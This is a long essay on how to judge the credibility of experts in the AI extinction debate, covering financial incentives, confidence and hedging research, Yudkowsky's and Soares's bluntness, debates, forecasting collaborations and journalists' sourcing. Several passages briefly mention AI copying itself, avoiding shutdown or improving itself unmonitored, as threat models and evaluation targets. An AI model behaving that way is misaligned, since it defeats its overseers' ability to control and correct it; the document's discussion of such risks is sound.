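The usual answer is that someone will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better if careful people do it first. This position is coherent, since an engineer who thinks the risk is 12% if her company drops out and 10% if it stays should want it to stay, even though she finds a 10% risk appalling. But the answer is also suspiciously convenient, because it lets people keep their shares while still fearing what their company is building. Every company can give the same answer, and each one that stays in the race because of it gives the others more reason to stay.

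Staying is therefore some evidence against sincerity, though not very strong. Suppose half of the engineers who really believed in a 10% risk would resign, while all those who didn't believe in it would stay. If an onlooker thought an engineer was equally likely to believe it or not, learning that he had stayed should lower her estimate of the chance that he believes it to one in three. If nine in ten believers would stay, her estimate should fall only to 47%. The strength of the evidence depends largely on how persuasive the usual answer seems to the people it benefits, and they probably find it very persuasive.

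Believers' actions other than building AI are also evidence of their sincerity. A company that wanted to stop but couldn't afford to stop alone would ask governments to restrain everybody, and Anthropic does ask for rules that could block its own models. Its $40 million in donations is weaker evidence, because that is about 0.004% of what the company was worth in September, and it could have spent as much on advertising.

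Sincerity doesn't remove the reason to discount a claim that serves the speaker's financial interest, because people can come to believe honestly what their pay depends on. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company has a reason to overestimate how much safer the world is with that company competing to build AI. His salary depends on the claim that his employer should keep building it, so that claim deserves a larger discount than his claim that AI might kill everyone.

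## Confident language, hedging and extreme proposals

Even listeners who know nothing about a speaker's finances react to how she makes her case. They tend to confuse how sure she sounds, how extreme her claim is and how drastic her proposed remedy is, although these can vary independently. For example, a doctor may be certain that a patient has a cold, or may suspect a tumour and ask only for a scan.

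Hinton makes the extreme claim that AI could wipe out humanity, but he thinks it probably won't. LeCun is very certain of his reassuring claim. Yudkowsky is almost certain that AI will wipe out humanity, and he wants governments to halt the most advanced AI work worldwide, by force if necessary.

### How confidence affects credibility

People often assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone call this the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In their experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. Both advisers were right about the same number of stocks, but one gave more extreme estimates than his results justified. Two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident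 one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

Confident speakers can lose more credibility than hesitant ones when they turn out to be wrong. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues. In the first, 48 students read a court transcript with a witness who was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt. They found the sure witness more credible than the doubtful one, but less credible if he had made a mistake about when a thief left the victim's room. In the second, 103 people heard two witnesses give conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first believed the more confident one. They switched to the other after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

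Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, worked out when each result holds. They asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. When participants could check the adviser's answers, those answers were either all right or all wrong. The 184 participants in the first experiment saw the true weights, but 131 of the 377 in the second never learned how accurate their adviser was. The table gives average credibility ratings, where higher means more credible.

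| What participants could see | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| The adviser was wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Nothing about his accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Other participants in the second experiment could pay to find out how accurate their adviser was. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% ever did, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, so confidence also made people less likely to check.

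The extinction debate resembles the case in the last row, because nobody can yet check Yudkowsky's prediction or LeCun's. If people react to AI experts as they did to these advisers, confidence will help both men whether or not it is justified. It may also push other speakers to sound surer than they are. Moore and Bazerman (2023), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a confidence "arms race" in which politicians try to appear more confident than their rivals.

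Showing confidence through manner is safer than putting it into words. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues had people compare a confident and a cautious adviser or colleague, then revealed how well each had performed. People thought worse of the confident one if he had put his confidence into words and then done badly. If he had done badly but had shown his confidence through his manner, such as posture or tone of voice, they still preferred him to the cautious one, unless his manner was clearly tied to a claim that had proved false. A researcher who predicts what AI will do by 2028 therefore risks more than one who merely looks unworried on television.

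According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively tend to see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers can also seem more expert by varying their confidence between predictions. Such variation is a better marker of expertise than confidence alone, since someone who knows a subject usually knows which parts of it are uncertain.

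### Certainty on both sides

LeCun is more certain than Yudkowsky, though people usually describe Yudkowsky as the extremist. Yudkowsky has put the chance of catastrophe above 95%, which means odds of more than 19 to 1. LeCun has put it below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping us out, which means odds of more than about 10,000 to 1 against.

LeCun's estimate could still be the more reasonable one. Most predictions that the world is about to end deserve a tiny probability, so it can take less evidence to justify 0.01% than 95%. But the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave a median of 5%, 500 times LeCun's figure. He needs a strong argument, rather than a calm tone, to show that their median is that far off.

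Some of the disagreement over P(doom) comes from people answering different questions. Carlsmith's first estimate of 5% was for a catastrophe by 2070, while Hubinger's 10% was for the next decade. Some estimates assume nobody intervenes, and others allow for governments stepping in. Two people could agree about what would happen if companies carried on without interference and still give very different numbers because only one expects governments to act.

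### Which admissions of doubt cost trust

Scientists sometimes hide their doubts for fear of losing the public's trust. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and found that the effect of disclosing doubt depends on the kind of doubt. The table lists effects on belief in the message, its credibility and people's willingness to follow its advice. The AI examples are invented.

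| Kind of doubt | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A range or probability | "The chance is between 10 and 20%" | Positive or none |
| A gap in knowledge | "Nobody has studied a system this capable" | Mixed |
| The possibility that science will change | "This is our best understanding so far" | Mixed, with few experiments |
| Disagreement among experts or in the evidence | "Other researchers think there is no danger" | Often negative |

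The pattern has exceptions that Gustafson and Rice's summary leaves out. In one study they list, on chemical hazards, giving a range raised trust but made the source seem less expert. Many of the experiments were also small.

The largest study they reviewed, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), reported five experiments with 5,633 people. Expressing uncertainty in words slightly lowered trust in the source, but expressing it in numbers did not. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* adds that a numerical range makes people less confident in the number itself, as it should.

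Jakob Jensen found in 2008 that 601 students trusted scientists and journalists more when news reports on cancer research included the studies' limitations. It also matters who expresses the doubt. In his 2007 thesis, *Simplifying Science*, Jensen tested 910 students and found that trust rose when the caveats came from the scientists who had done the research rather than from outsiders. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, describes a later experiment by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke in which readers of a news article on the genetics of depression found the research least credible when outside scientists expressed the doubts.

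Readers have good reason to react this way. A scientist who points out weaknesses in her own work is speaking against her own interest, but criticism from an outsider shows readers that someone qualified is unconvinced. Gustafson and Rice similarly say that disagreement is the only kind of doubt that directly implies that contrary evidence or experts exist.

Based on these findings, Hinton's "10 to 20%" should do his credibility little harm. But a range in a climate report usually comes from measurements and models, whereas Hinton's comes from his own judgement, which is roughly what Huang objects to. None of these studies tested how people react to a range they know is a personal estimate. LeCun is probably a greater threat to Hinton's credibility than the range is, because whenever both men appear in the same report, the audience sees experts disagree, which is the most damaging kind of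 doubt.

### Humility and insults

*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 people. Participants trusted a scientist more, and were more willing to follow research-based advice, when they read that the scientist was intellectually humble, meaning open to being wrong. It was less clear how scientists should convey this humility themselves. *Trust in scientists hasn't recovered from COVID. Some humility could help* (2024), by the same researchers, calls for more work on that question but warns scientists against overconfidence, refusing to change course and disrespecting other people's views.

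König and Jucks found that rudeness also reduces trust. In debates about health research, people trusted a speaker more when he wrote of "methodological mistakes" than when he called them "really dumb". If this also holds for AI, Senator Sanders probably weakened trust in the warnings by saying that only a "moron" would ignore them.

Tone is a poor guide to who is right, though. Cranks insult their critics, but so do experts who have answered the same bad objection for years, and anyone with media training can sound humble.

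### Asking for a policy

Many scientists also worry that campaigning for a policy will make them look biased. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this on 1,235 Americans, who read about a fictional climate scientist and saw one of his Facebook posts. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, which one of the researchers co-wrote, reports that the scientist was just as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he described new evidence. Calling for lower emissions from coal power stations did not hurt his credibility either. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

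Cutting coal emissions and building nuclear plants are both specific policies, so being specific can't have been the problem. A more likely explanation is that nuclear power was more controversial. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything. The experiment did not include party-political statements, and participants saw him campaign in only a single post. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warns colleagues not to take the result as a "green light" to say anything they like.

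If people judge AI researchers in the same way, calling for a ban on superintelligence will damage a researcher's credibility mainly among people who dislike the idea. Fewer people may dislike it than one might expect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. However, it is easier to agree that something is a priority than to accept the drawbacks of a ban.

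The demand now has support in Congress, where Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* objected that it would criminalise AI systems that already exist. That may be a good reason to rewrite the bill, but it is irrelevant to whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

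### The airstrike article and the book

The most notorious proposal came from Yudkowsky. After an open letter in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work for six months, he wrote in *Time* that this was not nearly enough. He said the most likely result of building superhuman AI in anything like present circumstances was that everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at the risk of war. When a reporter asked about the article at a White House briefing, people in the room laughed.

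Some readers took Yudkowsky to be encouraging violence by individuals, but he was describing how states might enforce an international agreement. States have used force this way before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Both attacks were controversial, but people could defend them without sounding like cranks because their listeners already believed nuclear weapons were dangerous. Yudkowsky's remedy sounds mad mostly to people who reject his claim about AI, so it gives them no further reason to reject that claim. But he does need very strong evidence, because starting a war over an imaginary danger would be a terrible mistake.

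*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Eliezer Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in September 2025, is just as blunt about the danger. But they are certain only that superintelligence would kill everyone, and don't claim to know when it will arrive or how it would do so. They compare this to playing a much stronger chess program, whose moves you can't predict although you can predict that it will win. Their confidence varies in the way that made advisers seem more expert, but readers still need to decide whether AI is enough like chess to justify their certainty about the outcome.

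The book became a bestseller and got very mixed reviews. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche complained about the writers' manner, likening reading the book to being shut in a room with irritating students who are trying mushrooms for the first time. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book's arguments were too weak to support such a confident conclusion. His criticism counts for more because it concerns the argument and comes from someone who takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously.

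### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of the book's message on an audience was an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven probability ranges for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

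| How much they had already heard about the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These people did not react badly to a very blunt speaker, which is some evidence that blunt talk does not always backfire. But they had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and the people it would have put off presumably stayed away. Another 40 filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Those who stayed may have felt pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

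Kestin and Soares also had no control group. To learn whether bluntness helped, they would have needed to give a similar audience a more cautious talk and compare the results.

The pattern in the table could mean that the argument is new to beginners and familiar to everyone else. People who had heard it before arrived no more worried than the newcomers, so perhaps the effect of hearing it fades, or perhaps the newcomers who chose to come were unusually worried already. Newcomers' confidence in their own answers also rose the most, although an hour's discussion can't have given them much chance to check what they had heard.

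### Should worried people speak bluntly?

Soares thinks that people who fear extinction should say so loudly and often. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners treat a view as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was far more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, and that it could start in as little as three years.

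His main evidence is the response to the book before it came out. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Well-known people with whom they had a slight connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well.

Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities emailed without an introduction replied, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some politicians praised the book in private but would not do so publicly, which suggests they still thought it risky to be associated with the view. People can also endorse a book without agreeing with it, and some of those who responded well said only that people should be discussing the issue.

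The opposing view is that bold claims make a speaker look like a crank and defeat proposals that might otherwise succeed. Soares gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law.

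Soares drew the opposite lesson from the veto. He noticed politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance objecting that AI regulation would help China or protect big companies from competitors, and took this to mean they had not understood that the bill's supporters feared extinction. He concedes that he and his friend each read the veto as support for what they already believed. His friend adds that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might have failed two years earlier.

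The experiments don't settle this disagreement, but they suggest how to be blunt with fewer drawbacks. Soares says that by courage he means the content of a message, not its tone, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. A speaker can say that AI may kill everyone while admitting what she doesn't know and treating her critics with respect. One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* preferred statements that leave the listener free to disagree to ones that assume everybody already agrees. Soares doesn't always follow this advice. He suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't, which puts pressure on them without giving them an argument. The question also makes little sense for LeCun, who is himself a highly cited researcher.

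Some activists hope that extreme groups help moderate ones by making them look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with 2,772 people, using fictional groups in the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. Yudkowsky's demands are radical, but he promotes them with articles and books, so on this evidence he probably does little to increase support for moderates such as Bengio. The experiments measured support for a group, which can rise without anyone finding its claims more believable.

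### When moderation looks dishonest

Soares's strongest argument for bluntness is that a mild proposal can make an alarming claim harder to believe. He asks why people who really thought everyone was going to die would put forward a bill about annual reports. Politicians who hear such a proposal may reasonably suspect that the speaker doesn't believe the warning, or wants something else.

This applies most to people who share Soares's near-certainty. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might honestly want safety reports, because they would help her find out whether it is really 1% or 20%. Someone who would prefer a ban may also support a weaker law because the legislature won't pass a stronger one. She can avoid looking dishonest by explaining this, but her opponents will then quote her as proof that the weaker law is a first step towards a ban.

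A person who thinks extinction is likely therefore sounds like a fanatic if he demands a worldwide halt, and seems not to mean what he says if he asks only for reports. Credible and fringe speakers would both demand drastic action if they believed in a drastic danger, so the demand alone does little to tell them apart. A reader can learn more by checking whether the remedy fits the stated risk. Yudkowsky's demand for a halt and LeCun's opposition to strict limits on AI research both fit their own estimates of the risk. That is a reason to think both men are sincere, but it doesn't help a reader decide who is right.

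## Answering critics and changing one's mind

Sincere people can be badly wrong, so it helps to look at how a speaker responds to her critics. Good answers are harder to fake than a calm manner because once she gives a definite reply to a good objection, specialists can try to refute it in public. A speaker with a weak case has more to fear from this, so she will probably give fewer such replies.

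A bad answer can look much like a good one to a lay reader. Anderson's test for dialogic irrationality identifies speakers who just repeat themselves, but cleverer speakers will give answers that resemble engagement.

| Good practice | Imitation | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the opposing view accurately | Refuting a cruder view that few people hold | Do the opponents accept the summary? |
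| Answering the strongest objection | Answering the silliest critic at length | Do serious opponents agree that their main point got a reply? |
| Sharing data | Endlessly demanding other people's data | Has anyone outside the team repeated the analysis? |
| Saying what would change one's mind | Naming evidence that nobody could produce | Could the evidence turn up within a few years? |
| Correcting errors | Confessing only to trivial ones | Does the speaker stop making the false claim? |

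### Scrutiny and harassment

Critics should meet these standards too, and they don't need credentials to do so. Nick Brown was a 51-year-old civil servant, three weeks into a weekend master's course in psychology, when he began to doubt a much-cited claim about how many positive emotions people need for each negative one. He emailed an American psychologist, Harris Friedman, who took him seriously. In 2013 they and the physicist Alan Sokal published a rebuttal in the same journal as the original paper, although the journal had at first objected that eight years was too late to comment. Brown was right, even though he would have been near the bottom of Anderson's ladder of expertise.

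Climate scientists have often faced another kind of critic, including some who send threats and some who publicly call for a debate while complaining to a scientist's university to silence him. Tobacco companies campaigned for access to health researchers' raw data, which sounds like a demand for openness. Industry sympathizers then repeatedly played down the link between smoking and lung cancer in their reanalyses.

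Lewandowsky and Bishop (2016), in *Don't let transparency damage science*, warn that people can exploit scientists' openness by making endless requests for information. They list ten warning signs but caution that none is conclusive by itself, as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Science transparency* (2016). In Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, Lewandowsky explains that the list rests on the principle that critics should follow the rules they want scientists to follow. If scientists must disclose their funding and commit to an analysis plan in advance, so should anyone who asks to reanalyse their data.

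A published reply, *Transparency much more complex*, called this approach simplistic and objected that it relied on testimonials from a narrow range of invited experts. The objection is fair. Scientists who feel persecuted are poor judges of whether their critics have a point, and an honest critic will also keep asking for data if a scientist is hiding something. What a critic does after getting the data is more revealing, because an honest critic publishes an analysis that others can check, while a harasser asks for more data.

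### How audiences react

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two German studies with 702 people that tested how people react when a researcher doubts his own earlier work or promises to do better. In the second study, participants read interviews with two fictional psychologists. One was asked about his earlier findings, and the other about reforms meant to make research more reliable. The table gives average ratings out of six.

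| What the psychologist said | Expertise | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of his future research |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had no doubts about his findings | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Nothing about doubts | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| He had some doubts about his findings | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |
| He would not adopt the reforms | 4.83 | 4.03 | 3.46 |
| He was undecided about the reforms | 4.86 | 4.38 | 3.76 |
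| He would adopt the reforms | 5.22 | 4.98 | 4.31 |

Admitting doubt made no reliable difference compared with not mentioning it, but denying doubt did harm. The result may depend on the kind of admission. Altenmüller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a science blogger who admitted a mistake seemed more honest but less expert. Their own participants were also unusually well educated. Nobody has tested whether an AI researcher gains or loses by changing his mind.

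Promising reforms clearly helped the psychologist, though he had only said he would change his methods. In the first study, a promise to adopt some reforms earned as much trust as a promise to adopt many. This is a problem for readers who use self-correction as a marker of credibility, because anyone can make such a promise. They should wait to see whether the speaker keeps it.

Some experts worry that answering a denier in public will make things worse. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch studied this with staged television discussions in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020). Two of these researchers had earlier run six online experiments with 1,773 people, five about a vaccine against an invented disease and one about climate change. In the vaccine experiments, participants heard or read a speaker argue against vaccination, for example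 by demanding that the vaccine be 100% safe. An expert then gave the facts, named the speaker's technique (in this example, impossible expectations), did both, or did not appear.

In the experiments, a science denier did the most damage when no expert appeared. Giving the facts reduced the harm to people's attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and to their intentions by 0.33, and naming the technique the denier used reduced each by 0.31. Doing both was not reliably better than doing one. Answering did not backfire even with American conservatives, who were more easily swayed by the denier and benefited most from the reply. But in most of the experiments, the audience ended up less favourable to the scientific advice than before, even when an expert had answered. An expert should therefore take part unless refusing would get the event cancelled.

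The experiments show that answering critics persuades people, but not that people can tell good answers from bad ones. The disease was fictional, so the audience could not check the expert's facts, yet the facts persuaded them. Pointing out a critic's misleading technique worked about as well, but a dishonest speaker could falsely accuse a fair critic of using one.

### The Munk Debate

In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a Toronto debate against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

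A shift this small is almost no evidence of who argued better. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) explains that the voting system broke down, so people voted later by email, and it is unclear how many did. Munk Debates (2023) said only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but three points is the net change, which would be the same if 10% had moved one way and 13% the other.

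The format also made it easy to leave good objections unanswered. Mitchell argued that a superintelligent machine would be smart enough to know what people really meant. The usual reply is that it might know and not care, but a commenter on von Wendt's post noted that Bengio and Tegmark didn't say this. Mitchell called their fears ungrounded speculation, which doesn't identify a mistake in their argument.

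A better exchange took place in the comments on the post. Von Wendt, who agrees with Bengio about the danger, had reported that Bengio put the existential risk at 10 to 50%. Bengio wrote that this was an estimate for the arrival of superhuman AI, based on a show of hands at a workshop, and von Wendt corrected it. Readers of the first version would have thought Bengio was more pessimistic than he had said.

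### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much longer attempt to resolve the disagreement. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, and everyone else was a specialist. The worried specialists were recruited through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31.

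| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance that AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

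The worried group seems to have conceded far more than the sceptics, but the two changes are similar in size when expressed as odds. The worried group's odds of catastrophe fell by a quarter, while the sceptics' rose by a fifth. The two groups' odds still differed about 200-fold at the end, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case explains little of their disagreement. A commenter did notice that the sceptics had left out the worried group's first point, that many things have to go right for people to avoid extinction. The groups still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether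 killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was expected to close only about one point of a 23-point gap. Another strong question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics typically distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would move them. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't exactly match the question about evaluators, but it was a real event. Sceptics who said in 2023 that demonstrations would move them should now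 say whether their estimates have changed, and by how much.

One commenter thought that failing to persuade people with such good records was strong evidence against the worried group's argument. It is some evidence, but checking forecasts from an earlier, larger tournament against what happened weakens it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in that tournament moved neither side much. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. According to Longterm Wiki, they had given an average chance of 9.7% to AI advances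 that then happened, compared with the specialists' 24.6%.

Adversarial collaborations also commonly end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Common ground and changed forecasts

Opponents can make progress without agreeing on a probability. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo's group expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change. That November, the two groups wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

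Kapoor and colleagues agree that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, so safety can't depend on training alone. They want to keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself or improving itself unmonitored, and they want developers to be more open and independently audited. But they also expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, and they support its spread through the economy.

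Such a statement is good evidence on the points it covers, because each side had a reason to reject anything that favoured the other. Someone who calls alignment a solved problem now has to disagree with prominent people in both camps. But the statement does not settle the main dispute or how likely extinction is. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project says it expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why they think a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

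Kokotajlo also revised his forecast in November 2025, saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and giving a new date of around 2030. That was a concession to his critics, although AI has advanced so quickly since then that his earlier date may prove more accurate. Ajeya Cotra has twice moved her forecasts earlier, according to AI Prophecy Index.

Comparable revisions by prominent sceptics are hard to find. This may be because sceptics are stubborn, but it may also be because people who give dates have to correct them, while people who call the danger negligible can keep saying so. Neither Kokotajlo's revision nor Cotra's was about whether very capable AI would kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute made revisions easier to see in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) by repeating a question it had first put to its panel in 2025, so that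 the new answers could be compared with the old ones.

### Refusing to debate

Both camps sometimes decline to engage. Mitchell would not give a probability at the Munk Debate, according to a commenter, and one journal editor told Thorstad that some arguments for AI risk were too silly to refute in print. On the other side, von Wendt admits that he would have been among the 8% of the audience unwilling to change their minds. When a critic called his forum an echo chamber, readers responded with many downvotes.

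One honest reason for refusing to debate a view is that a debate can make it look more respectable than it is. The vaccine experiments give this some support, since an expert's reply usually repaired only part of the damage. But the reason holds only if the view is baseless, and it is especially weak for a debate between Hinton and LeCun, who are both already respected.

Researchers can also answer an argument without sharing a stage with the person who made it, so refusing a televised debate should count for little against someone who has replied in writing. It should count for more if she has never replied anywhere and keeps telling the public that her critics are wrong.

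## How journalists choose and weigh experts

Most people see only the sentence or two that a journalist quotes from an expert's reply to her critics, so they depend on the journalist to decide who is an expert and how much space each side deserves. Few journalists can check a technical argument themselves. Jon Kåre Time (2025), a Norwegian science journalist, reviews research on how they manage in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a paper for the Reuters Institute in Oxford.

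### From the phone call to the quotation

A reporter working alone on a Sunday who has to write about the government's new dietary guidelines will most likely call someone already known for having opinions about diet. According to the research that Time reviews, journalists look for experts who are nearby, free at short notice, good at communicating and willing to state a clear opinion. One of the most important factors is whether other journalists have already used the same person. *Constructing Political Expertise in the News* reports from a survey of academics that experts' own preferences also affect who appears.

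Media appearances are therefore weak evidence of expertise. If journalists keep quoting an expert because others have quoted her, her tenth appearance is hardly better evidence of her competence than her first. Journalists sometimes choose well, as when German reporters covering Covid mostly picked scientists who knew a lot about it. But British national newspapers have also quoted supposed experts, supplied by public relations firms, who had false credentials or did not exist.

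Journalists also rank sources informally. They tend to trust university scientists most, because they see academic work as factual and free of political pressure, and are warier of campaign groups and think tanks. The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Laursen and Trapp found that in three Danish newspapers, independent researchers almost never referred to their own research and argued for some cause in over half of cases, while people from think tanks usually cited their own evidence. A computer science professor who comments on human extinction may also not be drawing on their own research, since few professors have studied the question.

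The media scholar Matt Carlson argues that journalists use quotations as evidence. A reporter can't state as fact that AI might kill everyone, but she can quote Hinton saying so and leave him to defend the claim. If he is wrong, her report that he said it is still accurate. Erik Albæk, a political scientist, has shown that journalists sometimes settle on a conclusion and then look for an expert to support it. If one expert won't, they can try another. A quotation found this way is almost no evidence of what experts think, because the reporter would probably have found one whatever most of them thought. Readers can't correct for this because they never hear about the experts who disagreed with her.

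Next, the reporter looks for someone on the other side. This can inform readers, but it also protects her from seeming biased. The tobacco industry took advantage of that by supplying experts who said the dangers of smoking were unproven. The result was false balance, giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is heavily on one side. It can happen when a reporter pairs an expert with a non-expert, or when she makes two experts look more evenly matched than they are.

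### Researcher, critic or doomer

The reporter also has to describe each expert in a few words. Forlini's headline called LeCun an AI "godfather", and Ma's gave Hinton the same title. The label fits both men equally well, so it can't help readers choose between them. TheWrap's headline about "AI doomers" encourages readers to dismiss people before hearing their arguments. "Critic" is more polite, but readers learn only what the person opposes, not whether she knows the subject. These few headlines don't show how often journalists use each label.

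Time advises reporters to tell readers about an expert's relevant expertise, what findings support the claim, and whether the speaker is presenting research or campaigning. A reporter following that advice would describe Hinton as a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to warn about AI and whose figure of 10 to 20% is a personal judgement. LeCun would be described as another pioneer, whose company is working on an alternative to today's chatbots. These descriptions are longer than "godfather" or "doomer", but more useful to readers.

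### How newspapers treated climate contrarians

The best evidence on how journalists treat dissenting experts is about climate change. In 2004 Max and Jules Boykoff published an analysis of global warming coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Of the 340 sampled articles that discussed the causes of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to the view that natural variation explained all of it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which the Boykoffs thought was closest to the scientific view. About 6% presented only the case for human causes, and another 6% emphasised doubts about that case.

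The Boykoffs also considered it a distortion when articles gave equal attention to cautious and urgent policies, as 78% of articles on policy did. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that they found a real problem in coverage of the science but objects that they confused scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. This is a good objection because the choice between policies also depends on costs and values. Reporters covering AI should also keep the two separate, since experts who agree about the risk of extinction may still disagree about a ban.

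Balanced coverage of the science then became less common. According to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*, Max Boykoff found that by 2005 and 2006 coverage in the same newspapers no longer differed significantly from scientists' views.

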